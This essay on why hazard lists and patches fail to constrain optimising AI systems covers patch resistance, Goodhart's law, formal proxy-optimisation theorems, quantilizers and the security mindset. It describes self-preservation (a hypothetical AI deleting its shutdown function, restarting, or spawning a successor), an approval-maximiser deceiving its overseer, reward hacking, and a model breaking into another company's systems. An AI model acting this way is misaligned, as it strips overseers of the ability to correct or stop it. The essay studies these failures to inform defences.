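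The programmers in the story also have a lot of help. They see every plan before the AI carries it out, and until the end the AI lets them edit its objective and does not deceive them. The article accepts that even the last step might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, though it advises against relying on this. Because the author chose each step, the story shows how the mechanism would work but not how often real systems behave this way.

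### Tic-tac-toe, chess and a naval wargame

Arbital gives three preconditions for expecting this pattern. First, the system must be a consequentialist, choosing actions by their consequences, or must run some other search that can find a similar option once people block the first. Second, the domain must be rich enough that people can't be sure they have described every relevant option similar to the forbidden one. Third, people must lack an exact specification of what they value in that domain.

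Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. If a designer forbids a program from playing in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works almost like the centre. Chess is too big to check this way, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a programmer never has to keep patching the definition of a win.

The article also describes an early chess program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmer forbids this, the program may well move its queen to the left edge for the same reason. A similar strategy can therefore appear even when the search is weak, as long as nobody has corrected the fault that caused the first mistake.

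Something close to the full pattern happened in the early 1980s, when Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules defined victory exactly but not the sort of contest the organisers wanted. Each fleet had to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led to using warships as the tenders and swapping them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make the swap slower. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so that the fleet would not lose agility. Lenat guided the program heavily, so this was a joint search by a person and a machine, but the rule changes still altered which strategies were worth using.

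### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* extends the idea to any problem that reappears elsewhere after a simple fix. People who call a problem patch-resistant are warning against naive solutions, but they may still think the problem can be solved. The article traces most alleged cases to one of two sources.

One reason is that some strategies, such as staying switched on, would help with almost any goal. In the article's example, programmers write a shutdown function, and an AI that can modify itself deletes the function because it can achieve more if nobody shuts it down. The programmers then penalise deleting the function or preventing it from running, so the AI lets the shutdown finish and arranges to restart afterwards. When they penalise operating after a shutdown, the AI sets up a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off.

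The other source is the complexity of what people value. In this example, the programmers want an AI to do good, and ask for smiles because smiling usually goes with happiness. The AI proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. The programmers ask instead for the brain states behind smiling, and the AI proposes heroin. After further patches, it proposes genetic modification and then a simulated world.

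These failures need different fixes. The shutdown programmers can easily say what they want, but nearly every goal gives their AI a reason to keep running. They would have to remove that reason, which a list of forbidden ways to keep running does not do. The programmers who asked for smiles cannot fully state what they want, so they need a better way to convey it. A hazard list might contain entries of both kinds without distinguishing them.

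The article compares this with an episode in the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, because earthquakes also set off alarms. Researchers who tried to express such inferences in formal logic kept having to add special cases. Causal models later represented the whole pattern compactly. Arbital treats the episode as a warning that endless exceptions are a sign of the wrong representation. The episode is also mildly encouraging, since researchers eventually found a better one. Arbital doubts that human values can be captured as compactly, because they have many independent parts and getting one part right does not make the others right.

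### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

If the set of options is fixed, patching eventually works. For example, if 20 harmful strategies score better than the best safe one and each patch removes at least one of them, the system will choose a safe strategy after at most 20 patches. New options keep the process going, and they appear whenever a developer trains a stronger model, allows more computation or connects another tool.

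Banning a harmful strategy also lowers the score that a new one has to beat. A system using a harmful strategy that scores 100 will ignore a newly discovered harmful strategy that scores 60. If the developers ban the first strategy and the system falls back on a safe one that scores 40, the 60-point strategy becomes the best available. Each entry on the list affects what the system does next, so developers can't judge the list by checking its entries one at a time.

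Good behaviour after a patch may be very weak evidence that the patch fixed the underlying problem. Suppose the haulage company thinks it equally likely that its new rule fixed the problem and that the rule only blocked one version of it. A month passes without trouble. If the scheduler had the same garages, lorries and computing power throughout, a superficial patch would also have produced a quiet month, say, 98 per cent of the time, so the company's confidence in a real fix should rise only from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. Suppose instead that the company opened three depots and doubled the computing power during the month, and that a superficial patch would then have failed 60 per cent of the time. The same quiet month should now raise its confidence to about 71 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a developer does learn much more from a calm period if the system's options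 have grown during it.

Arbital predicts that a system developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher level. This forecast is theoretical and may be too pessimistic, because a stronger model may also better understand what a patch was for. The article's concern about incentives seems better founded. A company under pressure to get its current system running will tend to stop patching when the visible problems stop, which is when it has the least information about the next problem.

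### Would anyone build such a system?

A commenter below the article on nearest unblocked strategies finds the reasoning sensible but doubts that it describes anything people will build. The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, because the reply uses the name Paul and mentions "approval agents", a design Christiano proposed.

Paul thinks nobody is likely to build a system that maximises one thing subject to an improvised penalty for bad solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". People who want to maximise something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. A goal with exceptions is just another crude proxy for what people value. Paul expects reasonable researchers to spend their time on workable designs, or on designs that fail for subtler reasons. Researchers who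 say the problem isn't real may simply mean that advanced systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals.

The person who answers offers to edit the article, so is presumably its author, and tries to reduce the disagreement to whether advanced systems will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". The author expects them to do one or the other, and bets that approval agents will too once somebody works out their architecture in more detail. The author also promises to state the conditions under which the pattern arises, which is probably why the article now lists preconditions.

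Christiano partly concedes the point. His Arbital blog post *In defense of maximization* considers a system that chooses each action to maximise how much a human overseer would approve of it, although the overseer reviews only a small fraction of actions. The highest-scoring action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one that comes with a persuasive but dishonest argument. Christiano accepts that an approval-maximiser would actively seek out such actions.

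Christiano nevertheless thinks the danger is manageable. The overseer judges actions, not outcomes, which leaves fewer ways for the score to go wrong. It could also call on equally capable AI systems to raise objections or argue for a different action. The designers might also make the agent's internal steps subject to approval, so that it would not search for ways to exploit its overseer. Christiano considers this last idea the most uncertain, and admits to preferring systems that do not use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

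Since then, developers have trained models on learned judgments of quality, which is closer to what Paul had in mind than a formula for happiness. They have also trained them on explicit scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, and added penalties, filters and instructions for particular behaviours they have seen. The objection therefore counts against the happiness story as a forecast of how people would design an AI's main goal. It is a much weaker defence of hazard lists, because a hazard list is a set of exceptions whatever the system was trained to do.

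### Learning from the patches

An AI system might be able to work out a broader rule from patches that are each too narrow. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested this with the example of a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. The owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. The owner forbids that too, and the pattern repeats with red vases and black ones with enamel. Armstrong proposed that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer what general behaviour they are meant to prevent. It might then conclude that it should not break vases.

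Some learning of this kind is unavoidable, because even the first patch requires the robot to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that a system given enough varied patches might go further and infer prohibitions quite unlike any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

People find the vase case easy because they already have the concept that covers it. Arbital makes the same point with the word "poisonous", which is simple to use even though the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. Language models have learned many such concepts from human writing. A current model told not to break white vases could easily guess that the owner wants to keep the blue ones too, but it might not act on that guess if a blue vase were in the way of finishing the job.

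The proposal is most likely to work when the rule that people intend is simpler than the narrow alternative. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner that prefers simple explanations will tend to choose the intended rule. But the same preference can mislead it. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain the reward more simply than any rule about careful cleaning. Armstrong recognised this danger and asked whether the system might learn to manipulate the human.

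Patches are also unrepresentative examples, because people write them only for damage they notice. A robot that breaks a vase and sweeps the pieces under a carpet will receive no patch for it. From the patches it does receive, the robot could reasonably learn either not to break things or not to leave the pieces in view. More patches of the same kind would not show which it had learned. Generalising too widely is also a problem, because a robot that refuses to go near anything fragile will not clean much of the shop.

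### Drug laws and the substances that follow them

Arbital observes that people sometimes respond to a new law by switching to a practice just outside its wording. The article gives no figures and warns that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms. Figures are available for drug control. Many drug laws name substances individually, and chemists and sellers look for unnamed ones with similar effects. The number of possible molecules is enormous, so the domain is rich.

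The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2025, including 50 that European countries first reported that year, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). The United Nations drugs office (UNODC) had counted 1,525 worldwide by 6 August 2026, including 110 that countries first reported in the 2025/6 period, and puts the average life of such a substance in a national market at under two years (UNODC, 2026). In 2024 alone, 755 were on the global market, 118 of them new, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026).

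These totals show that a list of named drugs needs continual additions, but not that bans cause the new substances, since sellers also introduce products to attract customers, and drugs go out of fashion. "Designer precursors" are better evidence that controls lead to new substances. They are chemicals for making illegal drugs and are closely related to the controlled ingredients. EUDA notes that they usually have no known legitimate use, so it is hard to see why anyone would make them except to avoid the controls.

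The history of HHC, a modified form of a natural cannabis compound, resembles Arbital's story about happiness. HHC reached Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis and came under international control in December 2025. EUDA describes two close relatives, HHC acetate and HHC-P, as replacements. Unlike in the story, however, most of the alternatives were available before the international ban took effect, since European countries had identified 40 substances of this type by the end of 2025. Sellers were already diversifying, perhaps because of national bans or because they expected wider ones.

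Governments have also tried banning whole families of drugs at once, as Arbital's programmers did with their third patch. China, a major source of synthetic cannabinoids, began controlling them as a class in July 2021. Supplies to Europe fell, and two of the dominant compounds became much scarcer. The neighbouring strategy in this case was to make the same compounds elsewhere, and production now seems to have moved to Europe, where police have dismantled laboratories.

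Since 2019, a family called nitazenes has largely replaced fentanyl derivatives among the new opioids in Europe. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and EUDA thinks a recent rise in reports of another family, the orphines, is probably linked to that ban. But European authorities had already seized more than 5 kilograms of powder containing orphines in 2024, so the ban may have sped up a change that was already under way. Sellers choose a substitute for its effect, price and legal status, not its safety. Orphines are not obviously safer than the nitazenes they replace, since five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

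Broad bans seem to help. EUDA says legal controls in Europe and in source countries have contributed to a fall in the number of new substances appearing each year, particularly in the families the controls targeted. But law enforcement agencies in the EU reported a record 55 tonnes seized or imported in 2024, up from about 41 tonnes the year before, although a few very large shipments drove the increase. Five substances made up almost 90 per cent of the total, and at least three of them came under EU or international control only in December 2025 or January 2026. Sellers apparently need only a few good unlisted substances at a time, so a list that covers a thousand others may do little to limit the trade.

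Britain went further in May 2016, when the Psychoactive Substances Act came into force. The Act banned the supply of almost anything people might take to alter their mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, instead of adding names to a list. It exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A Home Office review in 2018 found that open sales had largely ended and that use had fallen in the general population. Street dealers had taken over some of the supply, use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among prisoners and homeless people, and new substances continued to appear. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so it is difficult to say how much of the change it caused.

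People can still dispute what a general definition covers. Sellers of nitrous oxide argued in court that the gas was exempt because it was a medicine. Some prosecutions failed, but the Court of Appeal later rejected the argument. Altering a molecule no longer gave a seller much legal advantage in Britain, but claiming an exemption could.

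## Formal results on optimizing an objective with something left out

The history of drug control shows that sellers can get around a list, but it doesn't show when a gap in a list is bound to do damage. Several researchers have studied that question with mathematical models of an AI system that optimizes an objective which omits part of what people care about.

A task combined with a hazard list is roughly an objective with something left out. The haulage scheduler is scored on delivery time, with a very large penalty for each listed offence, and the state of the brakes doesn't affect the score. The match with the formal models is loose in three ways. Lists usually name actions or events, while most of the models use quantities, such as money or safety, that can go up or down. Some safeguards limit what a system can do without being part of its objective. For example, a scheduler without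 access to the maintenance calendar cannot postpone an inspection, whatever its score rewards. The models also tend to assume that designers know what they want but cannot write it all down, whereas whoever wrote a hazard list may never have thought of the missing hazard.

### When one omission is enough

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by *L* attributes. A person's utility, *U*, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy for *U* that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

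If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This may be harmless if the minimums are tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below if two conditions are met:

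- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

The result does not depend on how the robot optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the compactness condition fails, one can construct an incomplete proxy that the robot could maximise while repeatedly returning to an acceptable level of utility.

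Suppose the haulage company has 10 units of money to split between speed, *x*, and maintenance, *y*. The true value of a split is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra unit spent on either is worth less than the one before. The scheduler's proxy is ln *x* alone.

| *x* | *y* | Proxy, ln *x* | True value, ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
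| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The proxy rises throughout. If a company starts at (1, 9), the true value rises too until the money is evenly split, so the company is pleased with its scheduler at first. After that, each further shift of the same amount of money raises the proxy by less and lowers the true value by more. Between (9, 1) and (9.9, 0.1), the proxy gains about 0.1 and the true value loses 2.2. The proxy can never exceed ln 10, about 2.30, but the true value has no lower limit.

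Small changes to the example show what the theorem depends on. If the true value were simply *x* + *y*, it would be 10 for every division, so optimising only speed would do no harm. The compactness condition fails in that case. If the company reserves one unit for maintenance that the scheduler cannot reallocate, the true value never falls below 2.20, however hard the scheduler optimises. If the company instead adds maintenance to the score at a tenth of the proper weight, the scheduler allocates 0.91 to maintenance, for a true value of 2.11. At a hundredth of the proper weight, the true value is −0.02. A listed item may therefore give little protection if its penalty is too small.

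### Changing the objective as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then also a gain in utility. A company that had spent 4 units on speed and 4 on maintenance could let the scheduler spend the remaining 2 on speed, and the true value would rise from 2.77 to 3.18. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do reliably.

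The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up unmentioned attributes only when this serves the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from putting a little more of the scarce resource into it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, raising it also raises utility, at least for small changes. The person lets the robot make a small change, checks the result and chooses a new proxy. In the haulage example the sensitivities are 1/*x* and 1/*y*, so a company at (1, 9) should ask for speed until it reaches (5, 5), then stop.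 In the model, combining regular updates with a ban on side effects leads to the best possible state.

This result is encouraging for developers who revise their hazard lists, but its conditions are hard to meet. The person in the model can see the whole state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters, including those left out. The robot must not change things faster than the person can react or interfere with the updates. The patching cycle that Arbital describes is much less favourable, because people usually add a penalty only after they have seen a harmful plan. A quarterly review would resemble the model's remedy if the reviewers checked the brakes each time instead of waiting for a crash.

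### Four ways a measure can fail

Problems of this kind are often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional failure occurs because choosing a high score also tends to choose errors that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the simplest model, the score is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 units above average is probably only about 2 units better than average. Any inexact measure has this problem, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

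In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been only an approximation, or the underlying process may change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose deck was so slender that static wind calculations no longer applied, is arguably another example.

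Causal failure occurs when acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' recorded grades without teaching them anything. The connection can also break unintentionally, as when building many windmills in one place slows the wind that made the site attractive.

Adversarial failure is the only one of the four that requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A hazard list can therefore fail through regressional, extremal or causal effects even if the AI system has no goal of defeating it. But if the garages learn that the haulage scheduler favours whoever finishes soonest and start skimping on inspections to win its business, the company also faces adversarial failure, with people as the adversaries.

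### When optimisation still helps

A flawed objective does not always lead to harm. The outcome depends partly on how often the measure is very wrong. Suppose the score is the goal plus an error, and both follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher scores improves the goal without limit. They call this result benign, since the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero but this matters little.

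Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, are more dangerous. In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the highest scores are negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In one version, the goal averages 1 overall but only about 0.0001 among cases that score above 100. The goal declines faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone is not a sufficient guide. Neither paper gives developers a way to tell which case they are in, because developers would need to know how the errors behave in situations they have rarely seen.

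*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more general result for methods that choose among a finished model's answers. Under broad conditions, as the selection gets stronger, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction exactly once. In the haulage example, the true value changes direction once, at (5, 5). The company could easily stop there if it could see the true value, but it couldn't tell from the proxy that anything had changed.

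Skalse and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a proxy could be safe no matter how it was optimised. They called a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one of them. If the available policies include a continuous range in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does. If there are finitely many policies and they meet a mild technical condition, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. These results give some formal support for restricting what a system can do.

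However, optimising a hackable proxy is not necessarily harmful. A delivery score that ignores the drivers' tea breaks is hackable, but a company that optimised it might still end up better off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability does not distinguish a proxy whose optimum is beneficial from one whose optimum is a catastrophe.

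An objective can also go wrong by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system with a final goal and a stepping stone that helps it get there. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, and reaching the final goal means a long wait before the next reward, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the stepping stone forever. For example, a scheduler that earned a few points for every hour a lorry spent in for inspection might keep the lorries at the garage indefinitely.

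### Choosing from the top tenth instead of the very top

Developers who cannot specify an objective completely might still limit how hard the system optimises it. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a quantilizer, in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a competent person's. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from what is left. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

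The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The kept actions have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets zero, apart from one on the boundary, which may get a partial share. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then for every action

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

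Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E_D[*c*]/*q*.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what *c* is, and it applies equally to hazards on the list and hazards nobody has imagined, which is rare for a safety measure.

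In the earlier example with 952 permitted strategies, where the 2 harmful ones score highest, a random choice does harm 0.2 per cent of the time, and taking the best of 1,000 random draws does harm 88 per cent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer does harm 2.1 per cent of the time, which is the most the bound allows. Keeping the best of *n* draws has a similar guarantee, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because the chance that an action appears among *n* draws is at most *n* times its chance in one. For 100 draws, the bound is 21 per cent and the actual risk is 19 per cent. For 1,000 draws, the bound is over 100 per cent, so it doesn't limit the risk.

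A quantilizer may score slightly or far below a maximiser. If scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, imitation averages 50, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95 and a maximiser gets 100. But if a competent person would find a brilliant plan only once in a million attempts, the 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 100,000. It is therefore a poor tool for work that people would almost never manage themselves. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A rule that gives some action a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q* breaks the guarantee if all the cost falls on that action, so the best rule gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

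The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer might cause one in 10,000. Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further when the harm depends on the whole sequence. Each decision multiplies the limit by 1/*q*, so after ten decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer it is 10 billion times the expected harm under the base distribution. The factor stays at 10 if the harms add up from one decision to the next, but a developer would have to know that they do to rely on the lower limit.

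Hidden effects that can be good as well as bad also pose a problem. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee still holds if unlisted benefits have an upper limit, but weakens as that limit rises. Without a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. If 1 per cent of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1 per cent do 100 units of hidden good, the hidden effects of ordinary behaviour average zero. But if all the harmful actions score in the top tenth and none of the beneficial ones do, a 0.1-quantilizer will do 10 units of hidden harm on average. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that assuming limits on hidden effects is unrealistic for a fully general autonomous task.

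Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified games: driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and video pinball. In all three, systems trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true measure, and quantilizers did better on the true measure. However, only the hopping quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. These are small experiments, but they suggest that quantilization is better at avoiding bad results than at producing good ones. How to train a large model as a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

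### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy would have to contain to be safe under very strong optimisation. They assume that the agent knows its environment, maximises the proxy fully, and earns reward only for outcomes. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of acting with no knowledge, such as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the value of competently optimising a goal unrelated to what people want.

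To stay above a threshold *V*†, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about people's true preferences:

(1/*p*) × KL(*V*†, *v*).

Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose, *v* is close to the lower baseline, and KL is a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities. The factor 1/*p* appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy must describe enough alternatives for a safe one to be reachable.

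The minimum number of bits depends on the inputs, so the theorem alone doesn't show that it is large. With a threshold of 0.5, *v* = 0.01 and *p* of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues think the realistic figure is prohibitive, because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

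The more serious limitation is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning it is bad to break a white vase would not help a system infer that it is bad to break a blue one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, with the groups still independent of each other. They argue that the requirement would hardly shrink, but their argument assumes that the outcomes within a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. A capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "nobody is hurt", which would bring 1/*p* close to 1. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about a learner that barely generalises, but much weaker evidence about one that has learned human concepts.

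Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, for any budget of information, however small, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than acting with no knowledge. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that amount.

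Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University treats the problem as one of communication in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026). In the model, *N* agents, people and AIs, exchange messages about *M* objectives until their expectations nearly match with high probability. The task has *D* distinguishable states. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to *M* and to the square of *N*, even if every agent is cooperative, rational and has unlimited computing power. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits also grows with *D*. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the resources needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially with *D* when some important events are rare.

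Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the task space is large and samples are finite, because any feasible sample will under-represent rare states with high losses. No feasible process can therefore guarantee agreement about all of those states. This does not imply that a particular model will seek them out, or that they will score well if it reaches them. The argument about hazard lists needs both as separate premises. The bounds are also worst-case. In a summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi is optimistic that many real uses, such as coding, involve few values, and recommends intensively testing the most safety-critical parts of the task space instead of trying to cover everything.

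The same summary describes a second paper, in which Nayebi proposes a short list of safety objectives: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth and keeping side effects low. These rank strictly above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for violating one. Nayebi proves that, in a formal game about an off switch, the best policy under this ranking accepts human control, and that the chance of failure grows only linearly with errors in planning and learning. A commenter objects that an agent that is never certain may spend all its effort on the top objective and never get to the others. Nayebi replies that each safety objective tests a single step, so the agent can satisfy it without predicting the distant future. The commenter accepts this but thinks the hard part will be getting a real AI to be so short-sighted about the safety objectives. Nayebi also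 proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will ever behave catastrophically, though a tester can check efficiently for any fixed, finite period.

### Which assumptions current models meet

The assumption of an incomplete objective holds for current models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers train them on proxies built from human ratings, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks. None of these proxies includes everything people care about.

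Current AI systems do not meet the assumption of unlimited optimisation. Developers stop training after a finite time, and they often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier, pretrained version. They also revise the objective between versions, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But the objective may stay fixed throughout a long task, and an agent that can reschedule a whole fleet in minutes may change a great deal before anyone checks. How far an omitted attribute can fall depends mostly on the agent's access. An agent that runs an electricity grid can do far more lasting damage than a coding agent confined to a disposable copy of a program.

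Current models generalise well enough that Marklund and colleagues' assumption of independent values is false for them, though nobody has shown that they generalise well enough to be safe. It has also become harder to assume that there is no adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial failure because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their proxies, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were powerful enough. Since then, an unreleased OpenAI model has broken into another company's systems during testing.

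The usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model gives a considerably weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become, whereas the penalty limits an average over all actions. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with a small penalty, an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward. Suppose the pretrained model would take some destructive action once in a billion tries. Training could raise this to once in a hundred for a penalty of about 0.15 units, about the same as for biasing a fair coin to land heads 77 per cent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise it only to once in 100 million.

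## The comparison with computer security

A quantilizer's guarantee covers harms nobody has imagined. Computer security engineers want the same kind of protection, because attackers look for whatever the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and others took much of their case against hazard lists from computer security. Critics reply that an AI system in training is not an attacker, so lessons about attackers apply poorly to it.

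### How engineers and attackers think about failure

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card that the buyer could mail to the company with an address to receive live ones. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that a stranger could have them sent to anyone by writing that person's address on the card.

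The security mindset is the habit of assuming that a design has flaws and asking how somebody could make it fail. Schneier gives the example of a student on a security course who picked up her serviced car from a dealership by telling the attendant her last name. She asked whether a thief could do the same, while most customers would just be pleased that it was so easy. According to Schneier, good engineers think about how to make things work, and thinking about how to make them fail does not come naturally to them.

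Several readers disputed the contrast. One pointed to *To Engineer Is Human*, Henry Petroski's book about how engineers anticipate failure. HAZOP teams do spend weeks asking what could go wrong. Another reader drew a better distinction, which is that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider failures that someone causes deliberately. That reader added that accidents are often far more common than attacks, so the engineer is frequently the better person to listen to.

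Schneier also thought the mindset was much harder to teach than technical knowledge. *Security is Mathematics*, an early response, argues that it isn't specific to security professionals and that universities have trained people in it for centuries. Mathematicians do learn to look for counterexamples to general claims, but they usually work from stated axioms, whereas an attacker can break a rule that the designer never thought to write down.

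### Ordinary paranoia

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue, divides the security mindset into two skills. Many programmers have the easier one, ordinary paranoia, which means imagining ways an attacker might get in, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. The harder skill is noticing which assumptions a design's safety depends on and redesigning it to need fewer of them.

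Suppose a website has to check its users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the password file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk. The protection might have a bug, so they also encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else. But the website can still recover every password, and an attacker may be able to make it do so.

Hiding more keys helps much less than it seems to. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of finding each of seven keys, and these chances were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be one in 10 million. But if the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of reading the whole disk, that chance is at least 1 per cent. Each new hiding place also needs more code, which may contain a bug that lets the attacker read the disk.

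A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the website hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file cannot log in with the hashes, so the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret. It still depends on the hash being hard to reverse and on users choosing passwords that are hard to guess. Careful engineers therefore protect the file as well, and they add different random text to each password before hashing it so that a thief has to attack every account separately.

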